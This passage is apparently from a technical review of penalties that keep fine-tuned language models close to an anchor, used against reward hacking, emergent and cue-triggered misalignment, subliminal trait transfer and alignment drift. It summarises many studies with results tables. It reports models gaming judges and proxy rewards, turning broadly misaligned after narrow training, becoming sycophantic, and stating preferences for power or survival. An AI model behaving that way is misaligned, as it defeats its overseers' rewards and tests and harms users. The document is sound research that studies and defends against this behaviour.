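In the heavy-tailed example, KL falls as the gaming becomes more extreme, but chi-squared rises. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this difference into a guarantee. They assume only that the measured and true rewards have a correlation $r > 0$ on the anchor's own behaviour. Let $P$ and $T$ be the two rewards, shifted and scaled so that under the anchor each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

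$$P = rT + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

where $E$ is an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of $E$ by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

$$\text{gain in } T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in } P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With $r = 0.9$, a measured gain of 1 standard deviation and a chi-squared of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations. If chi-squared is 9 instead, the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees an improvement. KL can't replace chi-squared here, because the errors in the table can raise the average reward at almost no KL even though their standard deviation is finite. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, notes that the framework calls for staying closer to the anchor when the correlation is weaker.

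The guarantee also requires a distance measure that covers both the situations a policy reaches and its choices in each one. In a simulation of diabetes care, the measured reward included the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the anchor's choices, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize divergence between the policy's and the anchor's distributions of visited states and actions. They estimate this divergence with an extra network trained to tell the two policies apart.

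The table shows the true reward, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength.

| Penalty | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic policy | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, before training | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| None | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
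| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | −11.73 | – |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 | – |

All of these penalties prevented the collapse that occurred in training without one. In the glucose and pandemic simulations, measuring distance over visited states instead of actions helped much more than replacing KL with chi-squared. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, measuring over states is equivalent to measuring over actions, and chi-squared's advantage over KL was smaller than the variation among the KL runs. Visited states should matter more for agents that take many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength, but developers normally can't see the true reward.

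*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) combines a chi-squared penalty with KL for preference training. Its method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing $\ln u$ with $u + \ln u$, where $u$ is the ratio of the trained model's probability to the anchor's. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under KL alone can make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely as it was under the anchor, compared with roughly 11 times under the combined penalty.

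One of their examples shows why this matters when data are scarce. An anchor gives a decent answer, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two unusual answers 0.5% of the time, and one of these has a reward of 1. All other answers have a reward of 0. The developer knows all this except which unusual answer is the good one. With 100 comparisons between sampled answers, there is a 13% chance that neither unusual answer appears in the data, so training may settle on the wrong one. If it does, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ gives that answer 60% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.20, below the anchor's 0.255. χPO gives the wrong answer about 3% of the time, and its average is 0.47. A stronger penalty would raise DPO's average, but only to about 0.42.

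Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy whose answers the data cover well, whereas guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. The proof assumes that the comparisons come from the anchor's own answers, that preferences follow the formula DPO uses, and that the network can represent the ideal policy. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of the reward, so it may be very loose in practice.

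### A faulty reward stays faulty

Chi-squared and KL both leave the reward as it is. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL a "last-resort hedge" for this reason and argues for correcting the reward itself. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly says that, with automatic checkers, the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction.

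An anchor can even preserve gaming. If a checker gives real solutions and tricks the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps them in the anchor's ratio. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports one setting in which training without a penalty made tricks rarer than in the starting model. Raising the penalty weight $\beta$ to 0.3 removed that benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. In other settings, training without a penalty left only tricks, so keeping the anchor's ratio would have been better. The penalty therefore helps only if the anchor games the reward less than a model trained without the penalty would.

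### Why resetting the anchor can help

Ackermann and colleagues found that moving the anchor during training reduced gaming in summarization. It should have made gaming worse if closeness to the starting model were what kept the reward accurate. They trained four models on Reddit posts, using one reward model for training and a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge. The table gives the share of summaries that the true judge scored above the reference summary.

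| Model | SFT only | DPO | GRPO, fixed anchor | GRPO, anchor reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the models a good deal and made no real difference to the fourth. No fixed $\beta$ tried on Pythia 1B matched the resets. Lowering $\beta$ in step with the resets while keeping the original anchor worked better than a fixed $\beta$, but not as well as the resets.

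They also compared a run with resets at $\beta = 0.3$ to a fixed-anchor run at $\beta = 0.06$. In theory, the two should match after enough rounds. Both reached similar scores from the training reward model, but the run with resets had a much higher true score. Resets must therefore do more than allow further optimization of the reward. The prediction is only approximate in these experiments, because the software put its KL estimate in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

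Ackermann and colleagues' explanation is that resets lead training to flatter optima, where small changes to the weights barely change the expected reward. After each reset, the gradient of the reward grew sharply and then shrank, mostly after the reward had stopped rising. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the answers the model was now writing, so the next round began with a more accurate reward. Longer rounds worked better but took more computation. The gradient and the reward model's error fell together as each round settled, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove that flatness improved accuracy.

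### Penalizing the size of the gradient

A more direct test is to drop the anchor and favour flatness explicitly, by maximizing

$$J - \gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average measured reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The software estimates the effect of the extra term by taking a tiny step along the gradient, computing the gradient again on the same answers and comparing the two. In one mathematics experiment this raised the time for each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

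The argument for the method assumes that many gamed answers sit on sharp peaks of the measured reward. For example, an extra pair of brackets might make a judge model score a wrong answer as correct. If similar answers have similar true quality, a large difference between their measured rewards must be an error. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most 0.1, but their measured rewards differ by more than 2. If 10% of sampled pairs are like this, Ackermann and colleagues' bound implies that the reward model's average loss is at least 0.025 nats above the minimum. A policy on a flat optimum produces fewer such pairs, which reduces this source of error.

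The experiments tested the method on school mathematics with two kinds of reward. One was an exact check of the answer, and the other was a score from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer but was still easy to fool. Both rewards also included points for formatting. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

| Training | 0.5B, exact check | 1.5B, exact check | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
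|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With no penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy collapsed, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended far worse than it began. The anchor prevented most of that damage. With the exact check there was less to game, and the KL penalty only held the smaller model back. The gradient penalty did best in all four columns, but the comparison favours it somewhat because Ackermann and colleagues tried a second learning rate for it and report none for KL. They tuned neither penalty's strength for these tasks and repeated only the 0.5B runs.

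Ackermann and colleagues did tune the penalty strengths for general instructions, where GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. At 3 billion parameters, the gradient penalty won 59.2% of comparisons, against 52.8% for KL, 49.2% for resets and 44.2% for no penalty. At the two smaller sizes, it led KL by less than 2 points. Resets were about level with KL in this test, so their large advantage in summarization may not carry over to other tasks. When they repeated the process at 1.5 billion parameters with different reward models, the gradient penalty helped most when the reward model was weak, and resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

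The theory behind the gradient penalty makes assumptions that language models don't meet. It treats answers as points in a continuous space, with the policy as a bell curve around one of them. It also requires a measure of distance under which similar answers have similar true rewards, but in mathematics, changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A reward can also be wrong over a broad, flat region, for instance if a judge gives every long answer a high score, and a gradient penalty might then steer training towards the error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* likewise distinguishes a reward's sensitivity from its correctness. Because the method has no anchor, it doesn't directly protect abilities or refusals that the reward doesn't measure.

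## Which anchors prevent narrow training from causing broad misbehaviour?

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to game, but a model trained on bad examples can start to misbehave far outside their subject. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) describes the experiment that gave *emergent misalignment* its name. In 2025, Betley and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

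A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't count on spotting such data, because the flaws can be subtle. Changing the learning rate schedule doesn't seem to help either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 schedules on one model and dataset, and none gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. An anchor penalty is appealing because the company can apply it to every dataset without first finding the flaws. The anchor-penalty experiments below all use the same kind of anchor, the aligned model that training starts from, so they compare spaces and inputs but not anchors.

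### Outputs, hidden states and weights compared

In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on four datasets, each with 5,400 training examples. One contained insecure code, and the other three contained subtly harmful answers about law, medicine and security respectively. They asked each model 24 general questions and 30 held-out questions from the field it had trained on. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

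A good defence lowers the share of misaligned answers to general questions without changing the share in the trained field. The trained-field share shows whether the model can still learn what its data teach, even when the data teach something nobody wants, such as bad legal advice.

The comparison covered three kinds of closeness. The KL penalty used the fine-tuning examples as anchor inputs. LDIFS compared hidden states on the same examples at every fifth layer. Safe LoRA corrected the weight update after training.

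The 2026 version of the paper adds two defences that change the training conditions instead. *Persona-vector steering* adds an "evil" direction to the hidden states during training and removes it afterwards. The added direction already pushes the model towards bad answers, so training should change the weights less in that way. *Inoculation prompting* does something similar by adding an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" to the training examples and leaving it out later.

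The remaining alternative to an anchor penalty is to mix safe data into the training set. Here, the safe data are ordinary requests with good answers, amounting to 5% of the number of harmful examples. A refined version leaves out refusals and selects examples to which an aligned model assigns high probability and misaligned models assign low probability.

In the table, each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then the percentage in the trained field.

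| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 2.2 / 33.7 | 19.7 / 9.6 | 5.8 / 33.1 | 15.6 / 5.6 |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 |
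| 5% safe data | 0.6 / 51.7 | 2.3 / 21.2 | 4.4 / 52.0 | 1.4 / 17.2 |
| 5% selected safe data | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by 91.5% on average, but it roughly halved what the model learned in the trained field. LDIFS had almost no effect. On legal data, Safe LoRA removed more of the trained behaviour than of the general misalignment, the opposite of what a developer wants. Mixing in safe data reduced misalignment on general questions about as much as the KL penalty did, and it left the trained behaviour intact.

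Mixing had a different drawback. When the model was trained on the security data, mixing in ordinary safe data made 26% of its general answers incoherent, compared with 19% under no defence and 2% under the KL penalty. Selecting which safe data to mix in reduced this to 15%.

The researchers repeated most of the comparison on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, leaving out LDIFS and Safe LoRA. These are averages over the four datasets, calculated from the published scores.

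| Defence | Misaligned, general | Misaligned, trained field | Incoherent, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 44.4% | 7.7% |
| KL penalty | 2.8% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.6% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 4.5% | 31.7% | 6.1% |
| 5% safe data | 5.2% | 41.2% | 7.4% |
| 5% safe data, answered by the model itself | 5.1% | 42.9% | 1.8% |

Each figure behind these tables comes from a single training run. For the same strength of KL penalty on legal data, the paper reports 2.2% in its main results and 3.0% in its tuning results, so differences of about a percentage point mean little. The gap between the KL penalty and LDIFS is far larger.

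### Was the hidden-state penalty too weak?

A comparison between spaces is fair only if both penalties are strong enough to affect training. Kaczér and colleagues tried five strengths of each penalty. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers after training on legal data.

| Strength $\lambda$ | KL: general | KL: legal | LDIFS: general | LDIFS: legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 26.8 | 21.5 |
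| 0.03 | 18.4 | 19.6 | 26.0 | 21.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 26.9 | 20.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 25.3 | 22.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 26.8 | 22.0 |

As the KL penalty grows, the model stops learning the bad advice and stops generalizing it to other topics. Strengthening LDIFS, which keeps hidden states close to the original model's, has neither effect, even over a hundredfold range. The LDIFS penalty was probably too weak to matter, since a strong enough penalty should have interfered with learning the legal answers even if hidden states were the wrong place to enforce closeness. The other three datasets show the same flat pattern, and the largest strength tried was 1.0.

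The size of such a penalty depends on how it is computed as well as on $\lambda$. Each token has about 20,000 hidden-state values across six layers of this model, so averaging the squared differences gives a penalty about 20,000 times smaller than summing them. The paper doesn't report how far the hidden states moved in each run, which would have settled how strong the penalty was in practice.

The result is therefore evidence against this use of LDIFS, but only weak evidence about hidden states in general. Ustaomeroglu and Qu prevented most misalignment by penalizing a few well-chosen features at one layer.

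The KL results also depend on the dataset. With insecure code, a penalty strength of 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% while the model still wrote insecure code 50% of the time. With legal advice, no strength reduced general misalignment while preserving the trained behaviour nearly as well. The main table reports only one setting, which makes the KL penalty appear to interfere with the code task more than it has to.

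### What a KL penalty keeps a model from learning

Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task with redefined symbols to test whether the defences interfere with harmless training. At one level of difficulty, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so 4 + 2 is 8. Harder levels redefine all four symbols. After plain fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of problems at the three levels with redefined symbols. With the KL penalty at 0.1, it solved 0% to 1%, no better than before training. On ordinary arithmetic, it scored 48% with the penalty and 37% without.

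The starting model assigns nearly all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, so every correct answer under the new rules is far from the anchor, and the penalty applies on exactly those examples. Still, a penalty strength of 0.1 should not block learning completely. If the anchor gives the new answer a probability of one in a million, the task loss plus 0.1 times the reverse KL is lowest when the trained model gives that answer just over two thirds of the time. It would then solve a problem with three such steps about a third of the time. The near-zero scores may mean that the penalized model needed more than one pass through the data to reach that level, or that the software applied a stronger penalty than the formula suggests.

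The KL penalty worked better on a more realistic task, FoQA, a set of questions in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers. Each answer is a phrase from an accompanying passage. The starting model got none exactly right, plain fine-tuning reached 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached 44.6%. The model had much to learn here too, but it did not have to contradict its confident predictions. The anchor already copies phrases from passages in other languages.

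The 2026 version also includes a small reinforcement learning test, with three runs per setting. Without any defence, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 66% to 91% on school mathematics. With a KL penalty, it reached 88% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 78% at $\beta = 0.3$, but fell to 61% at $\beta = 1$. Mixing in safe data left accuracy between 89% and 94%. Persona-vector steering, which was very effective against bad advice, cut accuracy to 38% at the strength used in the main comparison.

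A penalty may also protect a model only while it is applied. Kaczér and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Turner, Soligo and others in which a KL penalty let a model learn a narrow harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned. The penalized model fitted its training data less closely than an unpenalized one, and it became broadly misaligned after a little more training without the penalty. A customer who keeps training a model without the provider's penalty could undo the protection by accident.

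### Measuring the distance on alignment examples

Both anchor penalties in that comparison used the harmful examples as anchor inputs, which is partly why the KL penalty interfered with learning them. In *Selective Generalization* (July 2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues instead measured the distance on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and wanted it to give bad answers about medicine and good answers about everything else.

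They compared seven ways of using the alignment examples or the aligned model:

- mixing the examples into the training data, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty on the examples
- a penalty on squared changes in the hidden states for the examples, at every layer
- gradient projection, which removes from each training step the part that lies along the gradient of the loss on the examples
- Safe LoRA
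- DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers
- O-LoRA, which confines the new task and the alignment examples to separate low-rank updates

The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between learning the medical task and staying aligned elsewhere. The hidden-state penalty and mixing did less well, Safe LoRA did worse still, and O-LoRA did so badly that the paper's plots omit it. Mixing in the examples without extra weight slightly lowered general alignment, while giving them extra weight raised it but worsened performance on the medical task.

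The ranking changed in another test. Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which the user either asked for an answer or proposed one, and every proposed answer was correct. The model got better at mathematics but also became sycophantic, confirming users' wrong answers to problems it could solve when asked directly. For alignment data, they used conversations in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake about a capital city. The KL penalty and the hidden-state penalty both looked promising, and gradient projection did best. The uncertainty was wide even with six runs per method, so this order is tentative. Still, the test shows that a hidden-state penalty can have an effect, which supports the suspicion that LDIFS was too weak in the other study.

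Alignment examples mostly protected behaviour that resembled them. In the sycophancy test, only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about that topic. A toy experiment with a similar model shows how this might work. The model learned to name a colour when given a point on a plane and a word from one of seven categories, such as foods, animals or emotions. The researchers then reversed the colours for words describing positive emotions, and accuracy in all the other categories dropped to zero. Adding training points for a single word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word but did little for the rest of its category. With five words, the benefit began to spread to other categories.

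Negative emotions, the category closest to the one that had changed, recovered most slowly. Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts the same difficulty for abilities close to the new task. These toy tests mixed alignment examples into the training data instead of using a KL penalty, so they show only how far the examples' effect extends when the model imitates them. A KL penalty on the same examples might extend it further.

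### Why mixing in data did well in one study and badly in the other

A reader of *Selective Generalization* was surprised by the gap between the KL penalty and mixing. The reader pointed out that if the alignment answers had come from the anchor, a KL penalty would amount to giving those examples more weight. The reader also asked how helpful and harmless examples could make a model less aligned.

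The authors replied that the answers in the mixed-in dataset had not come from the anchor. Mixing therefore taught the model that dataset's habits, while the KL penalty held it to its own earlier behaviour on the same prompts. They also acknowledged that each preferred answer had been chosen because it was better than an alternative, and that some were not very aligned.

As with PPO-ptx, the loss on mixed-in text changes the model from the first step, while a KL penalty starts at zero. If the dataset's answer opens with "Sure" and the anchor does so only 5% of the time, the loss on that word is $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$, and reducing it moves the model away from the anchor. A model can also memorize 300 answers, after which they have almost no further influence on training. The anchor's whole distribution at every token is harder to memorize, because it includes the probability the anchor assigns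 to each alternative.

In later experiments, Kaczér and colleagues also tried mixing in safe data with answers written by the model itself, which makes mixing work like a forward KL penalty. At 32 billion parameters, general misalignment was about the same as with ordinary safe data (5.1% compared with 5.2%), but incoherent answers fell from 7.4% to 1.8%. At least with this dataset, the source of the answers seems to affect the quality of the text more than the model's alignment.

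The two studies got opposite results with similar amounts of safe data, so the content of the examples is a likelier cause than the quantity. Five percent of 5,400 examples is 270, close to the 300 that Azarbal and colleagues used. They also found that a more varied safety dataset worked better for mixing than their original one. Quantity does matter within a single dataset. On legal advice, general misalignment at 7 billion parameters fell from 12.4% with 1% safe data to 2.3% with 5% and 0.6% with 50%.

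However, selection did not reliably help. At 32 billion parameters and 5% safe data, choosing examples by the likelihoods that the aligned and misaligned models assigned to them raised general misalignment on legal data from 3.2% to 13.8%. Also leaving out refusals lowered it to 4.0%. With 50% safe data, the full selection method beat unselected data on all four datasets.

The choice of anchor inputs explains much of the remaining difference in results. A KL penalty on the harmful examples directly opposes the task, so mixing looks better. A KL penalty on separate alignment examples leaves the medical answers free to change, and in that setting it works better than mixing. The papers also scored answers differently. Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer below 80 as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues used a threshold of 30, so an answer scoring 50 would fail the first test and pass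 the second. A direct comparison would use one model and one set of prompts, with a KL penalty in some runs and carefully selected answers in others.

Small differences in the data can also mislead. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that response length largely explained why a handful of aligned examples appeared to reverse emergent misalignment almost at once. Once the lengths matched, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

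### Misbehaviour that appears only in familiar contexts

Data mixing may also hide misalignment from the usual tests. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and GPT-4.1 reached 43% under the same prompt. The misaligned answers covered the same range of topics as ordinary emergent misalignment, but they appeared when the prompt resembled the training data.

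The cue can be a prompt's topic as well as its formatting. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise finds that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts have a similar structure.

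Training on good examples afterwards had a related weakness. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt. This was about ten times the rate without that prompt, but still low and far below the rate after mixing. Inoculation prompting could turn the training instruction into a trigger for misaligned answers. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, repeating the instruction made GPT-4.1 give misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions, or 11.6% if the model had written its own training answers.

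Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties or persona-vector steering, and Kaczér and colleagues' general questions contained no cues resembling the harmful training data. A KL penalty on alignment examples may have the same weakness as mixing, because both constrain the model in ordinary conversation but not in contexts like the harmful data. A KL penalty on the harmful examples constrains the model in those contexts, so it might leave less hidden misalignment, partly because it prevents some learning. Repeating the comparison of defences with coding, legal and medical cues in the test questions would test this.

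### Traits carried by unrelated data

Training data can also pass on traits without visible examples of them. In *subliminal learning*, a teacher model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls. The effect is reliable only when teacher and student start from the same model. A developer can't filter such data by reading it, so limiting how the student changes is a natural defence.

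Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a KL penalty for this purpose on five chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used the student before training, which they call the base model, as the anchor and measured forward KL on the training answers. Their method, *liminal training*, applies the full penalty during the first of three passes through the data and then reduces it steadily to zero. To measure the student's preference, they asked it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and computed the probability that the answer began with the teacher's animal, averaged over checkpoints during training.

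With number sequences, that probability rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.2 after liminal training. With worked solutions to school mathematics problems, it rose by 3.3 and 0.9 points. Accuracy in mathematics improved by about the same amount with both methods, 23.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 22.2 with liminal training. Results varied between models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 7 fewer points in mathematics with liminal training than with ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma-3-4B-IT gained slightly more with liminal training but still picked up some of the animal preference, which rose by 4.1 points, compared with 13.3 after ordinary fine-tuning.

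Rewording the prompts and freezing early layers were less consistent, and stopping training early did not prevent the transfer. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not compare penalties on hidden states or weights, so their results cannot be used to rank the spaces. They do show that the timing of a penalty matters. In one test, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on a teacher's French solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows the student's accuracy in mathematics and how often it answered English questions in French, again averaged over training.

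| KL penalty | French answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| First pass, then falling to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Rising from zero | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

An early penalty kept the student answering in English and let it learn most of the mathematics. The penalty that rose from zero also prevented French answers, so even a weak constraint near the start was apparently enough. The penalty's later strength mainly held back learning. The average for the last-pass penalty includes two passes with no penalty, so it can't show on its own whether the French answers had disappeared by the end.

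Removing the penalty did not bring the French back. In Turner and Soligo's experiment, however, the narrowly misaligned model became broadly misaligned soon after its penalty ended. An early penalty might therefore fail on data that keep favouring a broad change. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to study misalignment as a subliminal trait but could not reliably produce it in their models, so their evidence covers only animal preferences and one stylistic habit.

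## How much alignment is lost in ordinary task training, and what does an anchor save?

Bad advice and hidden traits are unusual training data. Developers more often fine-tune models on harmless material, such as mathematics or programming, and this can still make a model less safe. A developer can't predict the result of a typical run from the extreme case that Guo, Chen and colleagues found.

### Fifteen aspects of alignment

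In July 2026, Elcock and colleagues measured the effect more broadly. They took four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and trained each on competition mathematics and, separately, on programming. They tested 15 aspects of alignment before and after training:

- safety: refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks
- factuality: truthfulness and not making things up
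- stability of views: consistency and not flattering the user
- social harm: toxic language and stereotypes
- controllability: six aspects, including accepting correction, seeking power and wanting to survive
- following instructions

In the controllability tests, the model chooses between two written answers, so the tests measure its stated preferences rather than what it would do as an agent.

Each training method has 60 results, one for each combination of model and aspect, averaged over the two tasks. A result counts as equivalent to its starting value if a statistical test places the change within 5 percentage points.

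| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Equivalent to the start | 32 | 47 |
| Shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

SFT made 30 of the 60 results worse and 28 better, so the 4.96 points measure drift rather than loss. The changes ranged from −26.0 to +18.4 points, and safety, factuality and controllability moved most. A gain in one aspect doesn't make up for a loss in another. For example, a model that refuses fewer harmful requests is less safe even if it also becomes less sycophantic. The three shifts under RLVR were all in Llama-3.1-8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated much more.

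The comparison doesn't isolate the training algorithm. SFT ran for more than twice as many steps as RLVR, at a learning rate four times as high for mathematics and twice as high for programming. RLVR also had a weak KL penalty, and it trained on the model's own answers, which tends to keep a model close to its starting point even without a penalty. Each setting was run only once.

### What the KL penalty saved

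Elcock and colleagues then added a reverse KL penalty to SFT on the two 3-billion-parameter models, using the starting model as the anchor. The averages in this test cover 28 separate measures for each model and task, so they are not directly comparable with those above.

| $\beta$ | Average drift | Shifted | Equivalent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 | 49 |
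| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The penalty removed about half the drift at $\beta = 0.5$ but only 9% at 0.05. A small calculation suggests why the weaker settings did so little. If the anchor gives the next token of a reference solution a probability of 10%, plain SFT pushes the trained model's probability for that token towards 100%. With the penalty, the loss is lowest when that probability is 99.96% for $\beta = 0.1$ and 68% for $\beta = 0.5$, so only the strongest setting moves the minimum far from 100%.

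The anchor inputs were the mathematics and programming examples themselves, yet the penalty reduced drift in refusals, factuality and other behaviour that those examples don't show. But where SFT had improved a model's alignment, a stronger penalty tended to reverse some of the improvement.

Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the task accuracy of the models trained with the penalty, so some of the alignment the anchor saved in the sweep may simply come from learning less of the task. A KL penalty can have that effect: in Kaczér and colleagues' test, a penalty of 0.1 stopped a model from learning redefined arithmetic.

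### Would it help to stop early?

Stopping training sooner is a simpler way to limit drift, but much of the damage comes early. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics, its instruction-following score had fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint tested and by 11.8 at the end, so stopping at that checkpoint would have avoided little more than a third of the loss. Elcock and colleagues conclude that early stopping is unlikely to be enough, because substantial drift can appear by the time the model has learned the task.

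Some behaviours, including sycophancy, got worse and then partly recovered. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, saw the same pattern in harmful answers. They used LoRA to train four Llama and Qwen models for five passes through harmless data. Safety generally declined in the first two passes and improved later, and both models with 8 billion parameters ended about as safe as they began. The researchers don't know why. If this pattern is common, stopping training early could leave a model at its least safe.

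Elcock and colleagues found that the hidden states kept moving away from the starting model's even while behaviour recovered, so the recovery doesn't mean that the model has returned to its earlier state. They also examined seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each one, they measured the distance between the average hidden states for examples with and without the behaviour, then divided it by the same distance in the starting model. SFT brought the two averages closer together for several concepts, while RLVR left the distances mostly unchanged. With the KL penalty on Qwen2.5-3B, the ratio for refusal rose from 0.87 at $\beta = 0.05$ to 0.92 at higher values of $\beta$.

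These ratios correlated with behaviour across checkpoints and models, at 0.81 for refusal, −0.95 for power-seeking and 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems, the weakest of the seven correlations. The sign varies between concepts, so a developer would need to calibrate each ratio against behaviour before using it as a warning. Longer training also changes both the ratios and the behaviour, which would produce some correlation by itself.

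### When the reward has nothing to do with safety

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, offer a mathematical reason why RLVR might leave safety alone. They suppose that every answer follows one of a finite number of paths, such as different ways of reasoning. Path $R$ succeeds with probability $g(R)$ and is safe with probability $s(R)$, and training changes only how often the model takes each path. The best policy under a reverse KL penalty then multiplies each path's probability by $w = e^{g/\beta}$ and rescales. Average safety becomes $\mathbb{E}[sw]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, with both averages taken over the anchor's paths, and subtracting the anchor's own average gives

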